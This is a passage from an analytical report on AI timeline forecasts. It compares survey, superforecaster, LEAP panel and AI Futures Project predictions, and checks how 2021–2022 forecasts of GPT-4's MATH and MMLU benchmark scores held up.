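Respondents predicted the order in which AI would do the tasks hardly better than they predicted the timing. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected order and the actual one. This may be because many tasks had the same forecast. In 2022, the median answer was exactly five years away (2027) for 16 of the 32 tasks and exactly ten years away (2032) for another six. These 22 tasks ranged from folding laundry to the Putnam mathematics competition.

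Alexander connects this habit with Platt's Law, the joke that AI is always 30 years away. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later. That is halfway between no change, which would be expected if researchers had stuck to their original dates, and six years, which would be expected if they had always said the task was the same number of years away. On this view, the 2016 respondents did well partly because their usual round numbers happened to fit the years that followed, and the 2022 respondents did badly because the same numbers no longer fit.

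Such a habit would have kept the wait for HLMI at about 37 years in 2023, but it fell to 24, so something made researchers change their usual answer. The task results suggest that part of the fall was overdue, because by summer 2022 AI could already do several things that researchers thought were years away. GPT-4 cannot have caused this underestimate, although it may have helped researchers notice it.

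At least one of the 2023 forecasts was still far too late. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, but by Todd's account it solved one after about three years. VentureBeat reported that respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals. They expected it to write a bestselling novel about 20 years sooner.

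## Superforecaster and expert panels before and after GPT-4

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) required far more of its participants than AI Impacts asked of its respondents. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on their forecasts, worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and were offered rewards for accuracy. The superforecasters expected AGI-like systems much later than the Metaculus community did. They last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, so the results show what careful generalists thought just before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

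### The tournament's dates for "advanced AI"

The organizers asked when a single AI system with four abilities would be publicly known. It had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, do well on the interview-level problems in APPS, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of at most 100 hours of play.

The first three abilities resemble tests in Metaculus's strong AGI question, and the video game comes from its weak AGI question. The XPT question omits the strong question's model car test, so it requires no robotics. Hadshar therefore ranks it between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty, although a system could meet the strong criteria without playing a video game.

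| Group | Forecasters | 5% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 |

Both the experts and the superforecasters in the tournament expected AGI later than Metaculus did. When the tournament closed, Metaculus gave 2028 for the easier of the two systems it asked about and 2040 for the harder one. The experts' median was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060.

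Only about a third of the participants answered this question, and the "experts" included specialists in nuclear and biological risks. Discussion did not bring the groups together either. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' medians fell by 38% over the tournament, while that of the AI experts' medians rose by 35%. There were only nine AI experts, so one or two people could have caused the increase. The superforecasters' growing agreement does not show that their forecasts were accurate.

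The organizers also asked how likely it was that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. Experts gave 3%, 45.5% and 85% for the same years.

### The follow-up survey

Between November 2022 and February 2023, many participants completed another survey, this time without rewards or teamwork. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transform the world as profoundly as such systems would. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert gave it 25%.

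These figures can be consistent with a 2060 date for advanced AI, though they seem to conflict, because someone can reasonably expect a machine to pass four tests decades before machines can replace all workers. The groups also differ, since 78 superforecasters answered the survey and only about 33 had given a date for advanced AI. The survey ran through ChatGPT's release on 30 November, but this AGI question was new, so we can't tell from the answers whether ChatGPT changed anyone's mind.

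Other answers are harder to reconcile. Two survey questions were about economic growth of more than 15% in a single year, a rate far above anything in modern history. One was worded as a question about "transformative AI" by 2070, while the other had a deadline of 2100 and no mention of AI.

| Median probability in the follow-up survey | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
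| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Transformative AI (growth above 15%) by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

Growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the last row should be at least as high as the one above it, but it is lower in every group. If the same people answered both questions, some of them must have contradicted themselves by giving a lower probability for 2100 than for 2070, because otherwise the median for 2100 could not be lower. The mention of AI may have made rapid growth easier to imagine.

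Hadshar also found that about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet 38% agreed with the statement that it would arise within the next 50 years, or by 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. Two extra years can hardly explain these gaps, but some people may have applied a looser definition of AGI when reading the short statement.

Participants also gave later dates when asked about AGI directly. Superforecasters who took part in both exercises gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but the survey's figure for AGI by 2070 was 13%. Even with rewards and teamwork, question wording evidently affected these forecasts, as it does in the AI Impacts survey. The XPT's date of 2060 is best read as a forecast about four particular tests.

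### What participants argued

Participants who expected advanced AI to arrive early pointed to the language models and image generators of the previous year or two. Some thought that training larger models on more data with more computing power might be enough, without new theoretical breakthroughs. DeepMind's Gato, a single system, could already handle very different tasks.

One team argued that AI could pass the Turing test within a decade if language models kept improving as they had between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and included "the rumored upcoming advances of GPT-4" in that trend. Several months before GPT-4's release, at least some of the team already saw it as a reason to forecast earlier dates. Forecasters who had expected a large improvement would have had less reason to revise their forecasts when GPT-4 came out.

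Teams also cited other people's forecasts. One team noted that the Metaculus date for AGI had dropped by 15 years in recent months and that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had moved her dates earlier. The XPT's dates are therefore not fully independent of Metaculus's, and agreement between them would have been weaker evidence than it appeared.

Those who expected later dates doubted that scaling would continue to work or that anyone could pay for it. They argued that:

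- most human behavior has never been digitized, so training data would be missing for many tasks;
- the last part of a problem can take most of the work, as with driverless cars;
- spending on the largest training runs could not keep growing at its recent rate, because it would soon exceed the budgets of even the biggest companies;
- legislation, a recession, a war or some other catastrophe could interrupt progress.

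Some forecasters thought war could speed up the arrival of AGI rather than delay it, by starting an arms race. Members of one team disagreed mainly about how much history to use. Those who forecast early dates extended the trend of the last few years, while others considered about 75 years of AI research and its many overoptimistic predictions.

A strong new model like GPT-4 is evidence that scaling still works and that one system can do many things, but it is very weak evidence about the chance of a war or a ban. One team put the long-run risk of human extinction above 5%, which left room for advanced AI never arriving. Because of risks like these, a participant could have been completely convinced about scaling by GPT-4 and still have kept a late upper end to their forecast.

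### Why it helps to ask the same people twice

To learn whether GPT-4 changed participants' minds, the institute would have had to put the same question to them again after March 2023. An invented survey shows what such a panel adds. Suppose 100 people give the chance of AGI by 2040, and a year later 60 of them answer again alongside 40 newcomers:

| Average chance of AGI by 2040 | First survey | Second survey |
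|---|---|---|
| 60 people who answered both times | 40% | 45% |
| 40 people who answered only the first time | 20% | |
| 40 people who answered only the second time | | 60% |
| Everyone | 32% | 51% |

The overall average rose by 19 percentage points. People who answered twice made up 60% of each sample, and their average rose by only five points, so they account for three of the 19. The other 16 come from replacing 40 skeptics with 40 enthusiasts. Anyone who saw only the bottom row could easily conclude that opinion had changed dramatically.

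A panel also measures change more precisely than two separate samples. People differ widely about AGI, and in separate samples those differences add noise to both averages. In a panel, much of this noise cancels out because the same people answer both times. If answers have variance σ² each time and a correlation of ρ between the two times, the variance of the average change is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n* for a panel of *n* people, compared with 2σ²/*n* for two separate samples of *n* people each. With a correlation of 0.8, a panel of 264 people is as informative about change as two separate samples of 1,320 people each.

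Panels also have weaknesses. People who stay may differ from those who drop out, and participants may stick to an earlier answer to seem consistent. A change in a panel's forecasts doesn't by itself show what caused it, so the institute would have needed another round between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 to separate their effects.

Neither the XPT nor the AI Impacts survey polled the same people both before and after GPT-4's release. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, launched LEAP, a panel it polls repeatedly, in June 2025, more than two years after GPT-4 came out.

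### LEAP and the change it measured

LEAP regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. In LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the first wave, held in summer 2025.

Panelists forecast AI's effect on society by 2040, not the date of AGI. They divided their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10.

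*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports the change among people who answered both times, 264 of them experts or superforecasters:

| Average expected level in 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

New panelists cannot have caused these increases. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which closed roughly half of the gap between them. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by as much. Surveying two separate samples would not have revealed how many people lowered their forecasts.

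Forecasters can expect AI to have a greater impact without expecting AGI sooner, for example because businesses are adopting existing AI faster than expected. Despite its title, the article gives no comparable before-and-after figures for AGI dates.

### LEAP's forecast for AGI

The eighth wave included a question about AGI. The institute defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A footnote in the article instead describes the threshold as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar.

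Panelists forecast when more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system existed, not when it would first exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that panelists never agree before 2100, so it is not comparable with the medians from Metaculus or the XPT. With that chance included, the experts' probabilities are about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians is not exactly the median of the individual products. The same adjustment would put the superforecasters' 50% date in the mid-2050s if their forecasts are spread out like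 the experts'.

The XPT's date of 2060 and LEAP's date of 2047 therefore don't show that superforecasters moved their forecast 13 years earlier, because much of the difference comes from the condition and the two groups dated different events. LEAP's AGI requires professional-level work in every desk job, which seems considerably harder than the XPT's four tests. If the same people had answered both questions, a similar date for a harder event would suggest that they had become more optimistic about AI's abilities, but nobody has shown that they did.

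An earlier LEAP question that also relied on panelists' opinions had caused a dispute. In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each description as the best match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

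Critics replied that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain the candidate will win. Similarly, one panelist might be 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, and another might be 99% sure, but both would answer 30%. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, because in it AI could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. One report author answered that panelists only had to choose the closest match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower.

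The institute accepted the point about probabilities, and by early December 2025 it had reworded the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 AGI question avoids this confusion because respondents estimate the chance that a vote passes 50%. The 80% figure is therefore a probability, though it is still a forecast of what panelists will say about AI.

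### Shorter dates from the AI Futures Project

Six months after that wave, the AI Futures Project, the small team that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, published far earlier dates. The team had been revising its forecasts every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

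The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow things down. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest on the team, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

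Their main evidence came from METR, an organization that measures AI abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%.

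They then extended recent trends in several ways. Most simple methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several methods rely on data from Anthropic, including employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. METR's range for the overall acceleration was also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times.

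The METR report prompted other people to revise their dates too. Mowshowitz (2026) lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but notes that there are many skeptics. The same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

These dates refer to different events from LEAP's:

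| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Most panelists agree that a commercial system beats 90th percentile professionals at non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
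| AI Futures Project, top-expert-dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | "Superintelligence" | By 2030 |

The superhuman researcher only has to be good at AI research, and a company could use it in secret, so it could easily arrive before LEAP's AGI. The "superintelligence" that Patel expects sounds more capable than LEAP's 90th percentile professional, but the term is too vague to compare the two precisely.

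Different definitions cannot explain the gap between LEAP's forecasts for AGI and the AI Futures Project's forecasts for top-expert-dominating AI, which has to be at least as capable as LEAP's AGI. LEAP's experts gave AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039, while the least confident author at the AI Futures Project gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% chance before 2028. Even with a 40% chance of a deliberate slowdown that pushed the event past 2027, that author's forecast would be 21%, about what LEAP's experts gave for twelve years later. LEAP also requires a commercial release and a majority vote, which could add a delay, but surely not one of more than a decade.

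Some of the gap may come from timing, since the panelists answered before the METR report. But when they answered, Kokotajlo already expected automated coders by mid-2028, so the two groups disagreed about much of the same evidence.

Recent results favor the earlier dates. Experts and superforecasters in the LEAP wave also forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Their median answers were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, respectively. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress the most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take between six and 18. However, that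 record covers forecasts over months, and most of LEAP's probability for AGI lies decades away.

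## How GPT-4's benchmark scores compared with forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked within a year or two, while forecasts of AGI may take decades to resolve. In August 2021 and July 2022, forecasters predicted how well the best AI system would do on two difficult tests by 30 June 2023, three and a half months after OpenAI announced GPT-4. The 2021 forecast for the mathematics test was far too low. The best forecasts from July 2022, eight months before GPT-4 came out, were within five percentage points of the actual scores on both tests.

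### The two tests

MATH consists of problems from contests for strong high school students, and a model has to produce each answer itself. An invented example is to count the positive whole numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 7 but not by 11. There are 142 multiples of 7, and 12 of them are also multiples of 11, so the answer is 130, which a model would almost never reach by guessing.

MMLU, which is also part of Metaculus's strong AGI question, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. An invented example is "What happens to the price of an existing fixed-rate bond when market interest rates go up?", with the options (A) it rises, (B) it falls, (C) it stays the same and (D) it returns to its face value. The answer is B, and guessing would get it right a quarter of the time.

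Both tests are hard for people too. The computer science students who tried MATH scored between 40% and 90%, according to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. Someone who matched the 95th percentile of human test takers in every MMLU subject would score 89.8%.

When researchers introduced MMLU in September 2020, GPT-3 scored 44% and most other models did little better than guessing. The best model on MATH scored about 7% when that test came out in January 2021. The MATH paper reported that larger models did only slightly better on the test, and it predicted that substantial progress would take better algorithms as well as scale.

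### The forecasts of August 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley who helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. As Steinhardt explains in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), participants predicted the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first results came in a year later:

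| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

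Google published its Minerva model's score of 50.3% on the MATH benchmark on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. According to Steinhardt, Minerva raised the best score from 7% to 50%. If Google had published a day later, forecasters would have overestimated progress by about six points instead of underestimating it by 38.

In August 2021, Hypermind forecasters predicted a score of 21% on MATH for June 2023, and the actual result was 69.6%. They predicted 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, but Minerva nearly reached the 2025 level three years early. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress.

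GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU. In July 2022, after seeing the first results, Hypermind's participants still forecast a score of only 72.5% for June 2023. The August 2021 forecast for that date was probably no higher.

The participants may not have tried very hard. Each benchmark's $5,000 prize pool worked out to about $20 per person for each yearly question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a forecast could be on some questions, so participants could not always express as much uncertainty as they felt.

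Eli Lifland, who later worked on the AI Futures Project's timelines, took part in the contest. According to his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, he placed 70th of 146 on the 2022 questions but missed badly on two of them. He thought there was a 40% chance that a wider forecast curve would have brought the MMLU result within his 90% range. For MATH, where he had not used the greatest width allowed, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

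Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record. They used a tool that did not limit the width of their forecast. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Low pay and a poor website may have made Hypermind's errors worse, but Samotsvety's forecasters, who were well paid and did not use that website, also expected much slower progress on MATH than occurred.

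### The forecasts of July 2022

After the first results, Steinhardt urged machine learning researchers to publish forecasts for the following year. He published his own on 17 July 2022, after a one-hour exercise with his research group.

For MATH, he combined several estimates. The best score had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, and at that pace it would reach 85% by June 2023. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. Adding up the likely gains from known technical improvements also gave 71%.

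He also considered the chance that nobody would make significant progress. By his count, developers had released six leading language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If releases come at random at that rate, the chance of none in a given year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. Work aimed at mathematics could raise the score without a new leading model, so he gave a 12% chance of no significant progress on MATH. He first forecast a median score of 71%, then raised it to 73% because the Metaculus median was 74%.

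For MMLU, he began with two existing models that did well on different subjects. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, while Minerva was much better at science and mathematics. He calculated that a model with the strengths of both would score 74.2%. Progress at three quarters of the recent pace would add about 11 points to that, while the specific improvements he could think of would add five. He settled on a median forecast of 82%.

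| Median forecast for 30 June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| **Result** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

The MMLU result is GPT-4's own score. The MATH result comes from a version of GPT-4 that researchers had trained further on mathematics.

Steinhardt reports that the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and GPT-4's MMLU result at his 66th, meaning that he had given a 41% chance of a lower score on MATH and a 66% chance of a lower score on MMLU. His MATH forecast gave a 33% chance of a score below 66% and a 50% chance of a score below 73%, and the actual score was about halfway between 66% and 73%.

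He concludes that he and Metaculus were both well calibrated, though he notes that this rests on only two questions. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, a result is equally likely to fall at any percentile, so two independent results would both land in the middle half of the forecasts only a quarter of the time. This would happen more often if the forecasts were much too wide. Two good results therefore make a gross error unlikely but are weak evidence of calibration.

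Metaculus' success is also not fully independent of Steinhardt's, since he had moved his MATH forecast toward the community's. That community was small on this question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which opened on 4 July 2022 and had attracted only 60 forecasters by October 2025. Metaculus has also done less well on other AI questions. In the tournament that Prieto reviewed for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the site narrowly beat chance and did worse than its average on questions about quantities and dates.

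The Hypermind forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, where the result fell within their fairly narrow range. They missed badly again on MMLU, even though they had until 14 August to revise their forecasts. By then they could have read Steinhardt's post, in which he pointed out that their median was below the 74.2% that a combination of two existing models could reach. The limit on the width of their range could explain why the result fell so far outside it, but not why their median was 14 points too low, which implied twice as many errors as GPT-4 made.

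A participant in the contest suggested that Hypermind's forecasters were less well informed, and recalled that the site plotted the current score, which could have led people to forecast something close to it. The participant also wondered whether the 2022 forecast still included predictions from 2021 that people had never updated, which would explain part of the error.

### How well Steinhardt's reasons held up

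A forecaster can reach the right number for the wrong reasons, so Steinhardt went back to the improvements he had listed and estimated what each had contributed to the MATH result:

| Source of improvement on MATH | Gain he thought plausible in 2022 | Gain he estimated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among several answers better than by majority vote | 8 points, possibly 25 | None that counted |
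| More training on mathematics | About 5 points | −1 point |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5 points, possibly 10 | 8 points |
| Training on the right amount of data for the model's size | 4 points | 4 points |
| A larger model | About 2 points | 5 points |
| More training data overall | Not considered | 2 points |

He had foreseen most of the important factors and estimated their size reasonably well. But he had forgotten that new models usually train on more data as well as being larger. He had also overlooked the possibility that the amount of mathematical training text would fall. Minerva had trained on 26 billion tokens of it, while the researchers who adapted GPT-4 used only 1.5 billion.

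The largest gain may have been accidental. The researchers had GPT-4 solve practice problems, then trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer. They only wanted to teach it to write each step on a new line, but Steinhardt suspects that this also made it more accurate. Similar training had raised another model's score on simpler math problems from 74% to 82%, also a gain of eight points.

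In majority voting, a model solves each problem many times and submits the most common answer. The same researchers found a better method, which added about ten points, but it relied on training data that the forecasting question did not allow, so the official score uses majority voting.

These estimates were made after the fact, and nobody removed one factor at a time to measure its effect. OpenAI hadn't published enough about GPT-4's training for anyone to check them. They add up to 18 points, 1.3 less than the actual rise from 50.3% to 69.6%.

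The same estimates give a rough idea of how GPT-4 would have done on MATH without the extra training. Its size and original training account for 11 of the points it gained over Minerva, which suggests a score of about 61% with majority voting. Voting had added almost 17 points to Minerva's score. If it added as much to GPT-4's, the model would have scored in the mid-40s when answering each problem once, which is below Minerva's record. The MATH result therefore depended on someone choosing to adapt GPT-4 as well as on OpenAI building it. Even in hindsight, Steinhardt doesn't think it was obvious that both would happen in time.

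Steinhardt had expected general improvements in language models to raise MMLU scores more than work aimed at the test, and he was right. GPT-4 set the record with five example questions in its prompt and no extra training. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* excluded models trained specifically on MMLU data, but that rule did not affect the result.

He had also mentioned better step-by-step reasoning and systems that look up information, but GPT-4's record score used neither. Developers already knew how to improve step-by-step reasoning, but nobody had formally reported an MMLU score for GPT-4 using those methods. With more effort, GPT-4 could therefore probably have scored somewhat higher than the official record.

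### The XPT's forecasts for 2024

The XPT asked for scores in 2024 and 2030, so its participants did not forecast the June 2023 results directly.

In the first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva scored 50% at about the time those forecasts were due. Steinhardt thinks some superforecasters may have run out of time to update, and that the AI experts may have given much higher forecasts simply because they had heard about Minerva. Later in the tournament, one participant cited Steinhardt's earlier comparison of 50.3% with 12.7% as a warning against underestimating progress.

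By the end, the AI experts' median forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 80%, and they gave a 5% chance of a score above 95%. Steinhardt's median was similar, at 80.7%, but he gave a 5% chance of a score above 97.5%.

When he compared the groups in August 2023, the 2024 results were still unknown, so he used the latest Metaculus forecasts as a substitute. Their medians were 88.9% for MATH and 90.2% for MMLU, higher than those of either XPT group. He then checked how likely Metaculus thought it was that the result would exceed each group's 95th percentile:

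| Forecast made in 2022 | MATH in 2024 | MMLU in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | |

If the 2022 forecasts had been as good as the later Metaculus ones, these figures would have been close to 5%. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and the Hypermind forecasters. The ranking favors Metaculus because he judged the XPT groups by how closely their forecasts matched those on Metaculus. It also favors Steinhardt, whose views in 2022 were similar to the Metaculus forecasts.

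*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, in its review of Steinhardt's experiment, reports that machine learning researchers became better calibrated over these two years while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Little evidence supports the claim about researchers, because hardly any of them had registered forecasts in 2021, and Steinhardt's low opinion of their foresight came from casual conversations. He suspects that researchers did better in 2022 partly because they were now making formal forecasts with a small reward for accuracy. The researchers who agreed to take part may also have been better forecasters than their colleagues.

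### How the XPT forecasts resolved

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened. By 2025, the institute could score four AI outcomes, including results on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students:

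| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had expected slower progress on all four, and the superforecasters were further off on each. The probabilities for the three test scores are presumably the chances of a result at least as high as the actual one. If so, the MATH and MMLU results were high in the superforecasters' range but below their 95th percentile. In 2023, Metaculus had given an even chance that the MMLU result would exceed that percentile. The superforecasters therefore underestimated progress, but by less than Steinhardt's comparison had suggested.

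The AI experts' forecasts were more accurate, though they still underestimated progress. Like the milestones in the AI Impacts survey, the four outcomes are not independent of one another.

Across all 38 of the tournament's resolved questions, the superforecasters' accuracy was nearly identical to that of experts forecasting in their own fields. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, for example, expecting green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. So the gap on AI does not seem to reflect a general lack of forecasting skill among the superforecasters.

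The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule, partly because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. But neither rule would have worked well for MATH in July 2022. Assuming no change would have given 50.3% for June 2023, about 19 points too low, and extending the trend would have given 85%, about 15 points too high.

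Accuracy on these short-term questions was also almost unrelated to how likely participants thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The institute tested this for risk forecasts, not AGI dates, but the result is a reason to be cautious about trusting someone's long-range view of AI because they predicted a test score well. The institute can make a more direct check in 2030, when it can resolve whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists.

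### Calculators and early knowledge of GPT-4

A comment under *AI forecasting two years in* started a dispute about which MATH scores should count. Researchers had just reported 84.3% for GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that can write and run programs. One commenter, who had apparently helped collect human scores for MATH, replied that the test did not allow calculators. Some of the contest problems have only about 1,000 possible answers, so a short program can try them all. The score would then partly measure the ability to write such a program instead of solving the problem.

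Another commenter thought nothing in the Metaculus question excluded tools. The objector pointed to an explanation posted under a related question in early 2022. In July 2022, Steinhardt had listed calculators as a possible source of improvement and given about a 50% chance that someone would try one if a major lab worked on mathematics. He also had the final say on unclear MATH results while forecasting them, which he admitted was not ideal.

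The 84.3% score came in August 2023, too late to affect the June result. If it had come in time and been counted, it would have fallen at about his 80th percentile, and his forecasts would have looked too cautious on both tests. The choice of which score to count also matters for later claims. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) uses 84.3% as the best MATH score of 2023 and compares it with the 90% expected of an Olympiad gold medalist. The June record without tools, 69.6%, was much further from 90%.

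Another possible problem is that some forecasters had inside information. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Someone replied that prediction markets should welcome inside information, but others objected that using it would break a promise of confidentiality.

Other insiders may have been less careful, but there is little sign that they affected the results. Hypermind's MMLU forecast was 14 points too low, and the XPT's superforecasters, who could still update in October 2022, also made forecasts that were too low. Steinhardt based his July forecast on public evidence and explained each step. The Metaculus forecast for MMLU was similar to his, and it would probably have been clearly higher if a few insiders had raised it.

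### Surprise in 2021 and surprise in mid-2022

The GPT-4 system's MATH score in June 2023 was nearly 49 points above the August 2021 forecast. But Minerva had shown that this forecast was too low before GPT-4 came out. By July 2022, Steinhardt and Metaculus expected scores of 73% and 74%, slightly higher than the GPT-4 system's eventual score.

GPT-4's score was more of a surprise on MMLU. In October 2022, a Google model scored 75.2%, at about the 21st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023. GPT-4 then beat that score by 11 points. Steinhardt and the Metaculus forecasters had both expected a new leading language model, and their forecasts would have looked too optimistic without one. Steinhardt had put the chance of at least one within the year at 82%, and GPT-4 scored about four points above his median forecast.

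For someone who shared his view, the MMLU score was therefore a mild reason to expect faster progress, and the MATH score a mild reason to expect slower progress. The MMLU score was a much stronger reason for Hypermind's forecasters to revise their forecasts. This fits the Metaculus record, where most of the shift toward earlier AGI dates also came before GPT-4's release.

Accurate benchmark forecasts did not always mean that people foresaw what the models could do. The Planned Obsolescence post, written by a grantmaker, describes conversations with many researchers who were surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning, even after using the free version of ChatGPT. A person can correctly predict a score of 86% on exam questions without a clear idea of how useful a model with that score will be at work.

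MATH and MMLU no longer distinguish the strongest models well. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on MATH in September 2024, and by 2025 the best models had passed 97% on a 500-problem subset. Hypermind's forecasters had expected 52% on MATH by June 2025. On MMLU, the best models have passed the expert-level score of 89.8%.

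## Why individual forecasters changed their dates

The medians from Metaculus and the surveys come without reasons, but a few people published an old date, a new date and an explanation, so readers can check whether they credited GPT-4. These people are not a representative sample of AI researchers, because they chose to speak and because reporters look for well-known people who have changed their minds. Most also explained the change afterwards, and may have been wrong about what caused it.

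### Ajeya Cotra's update of August 2022

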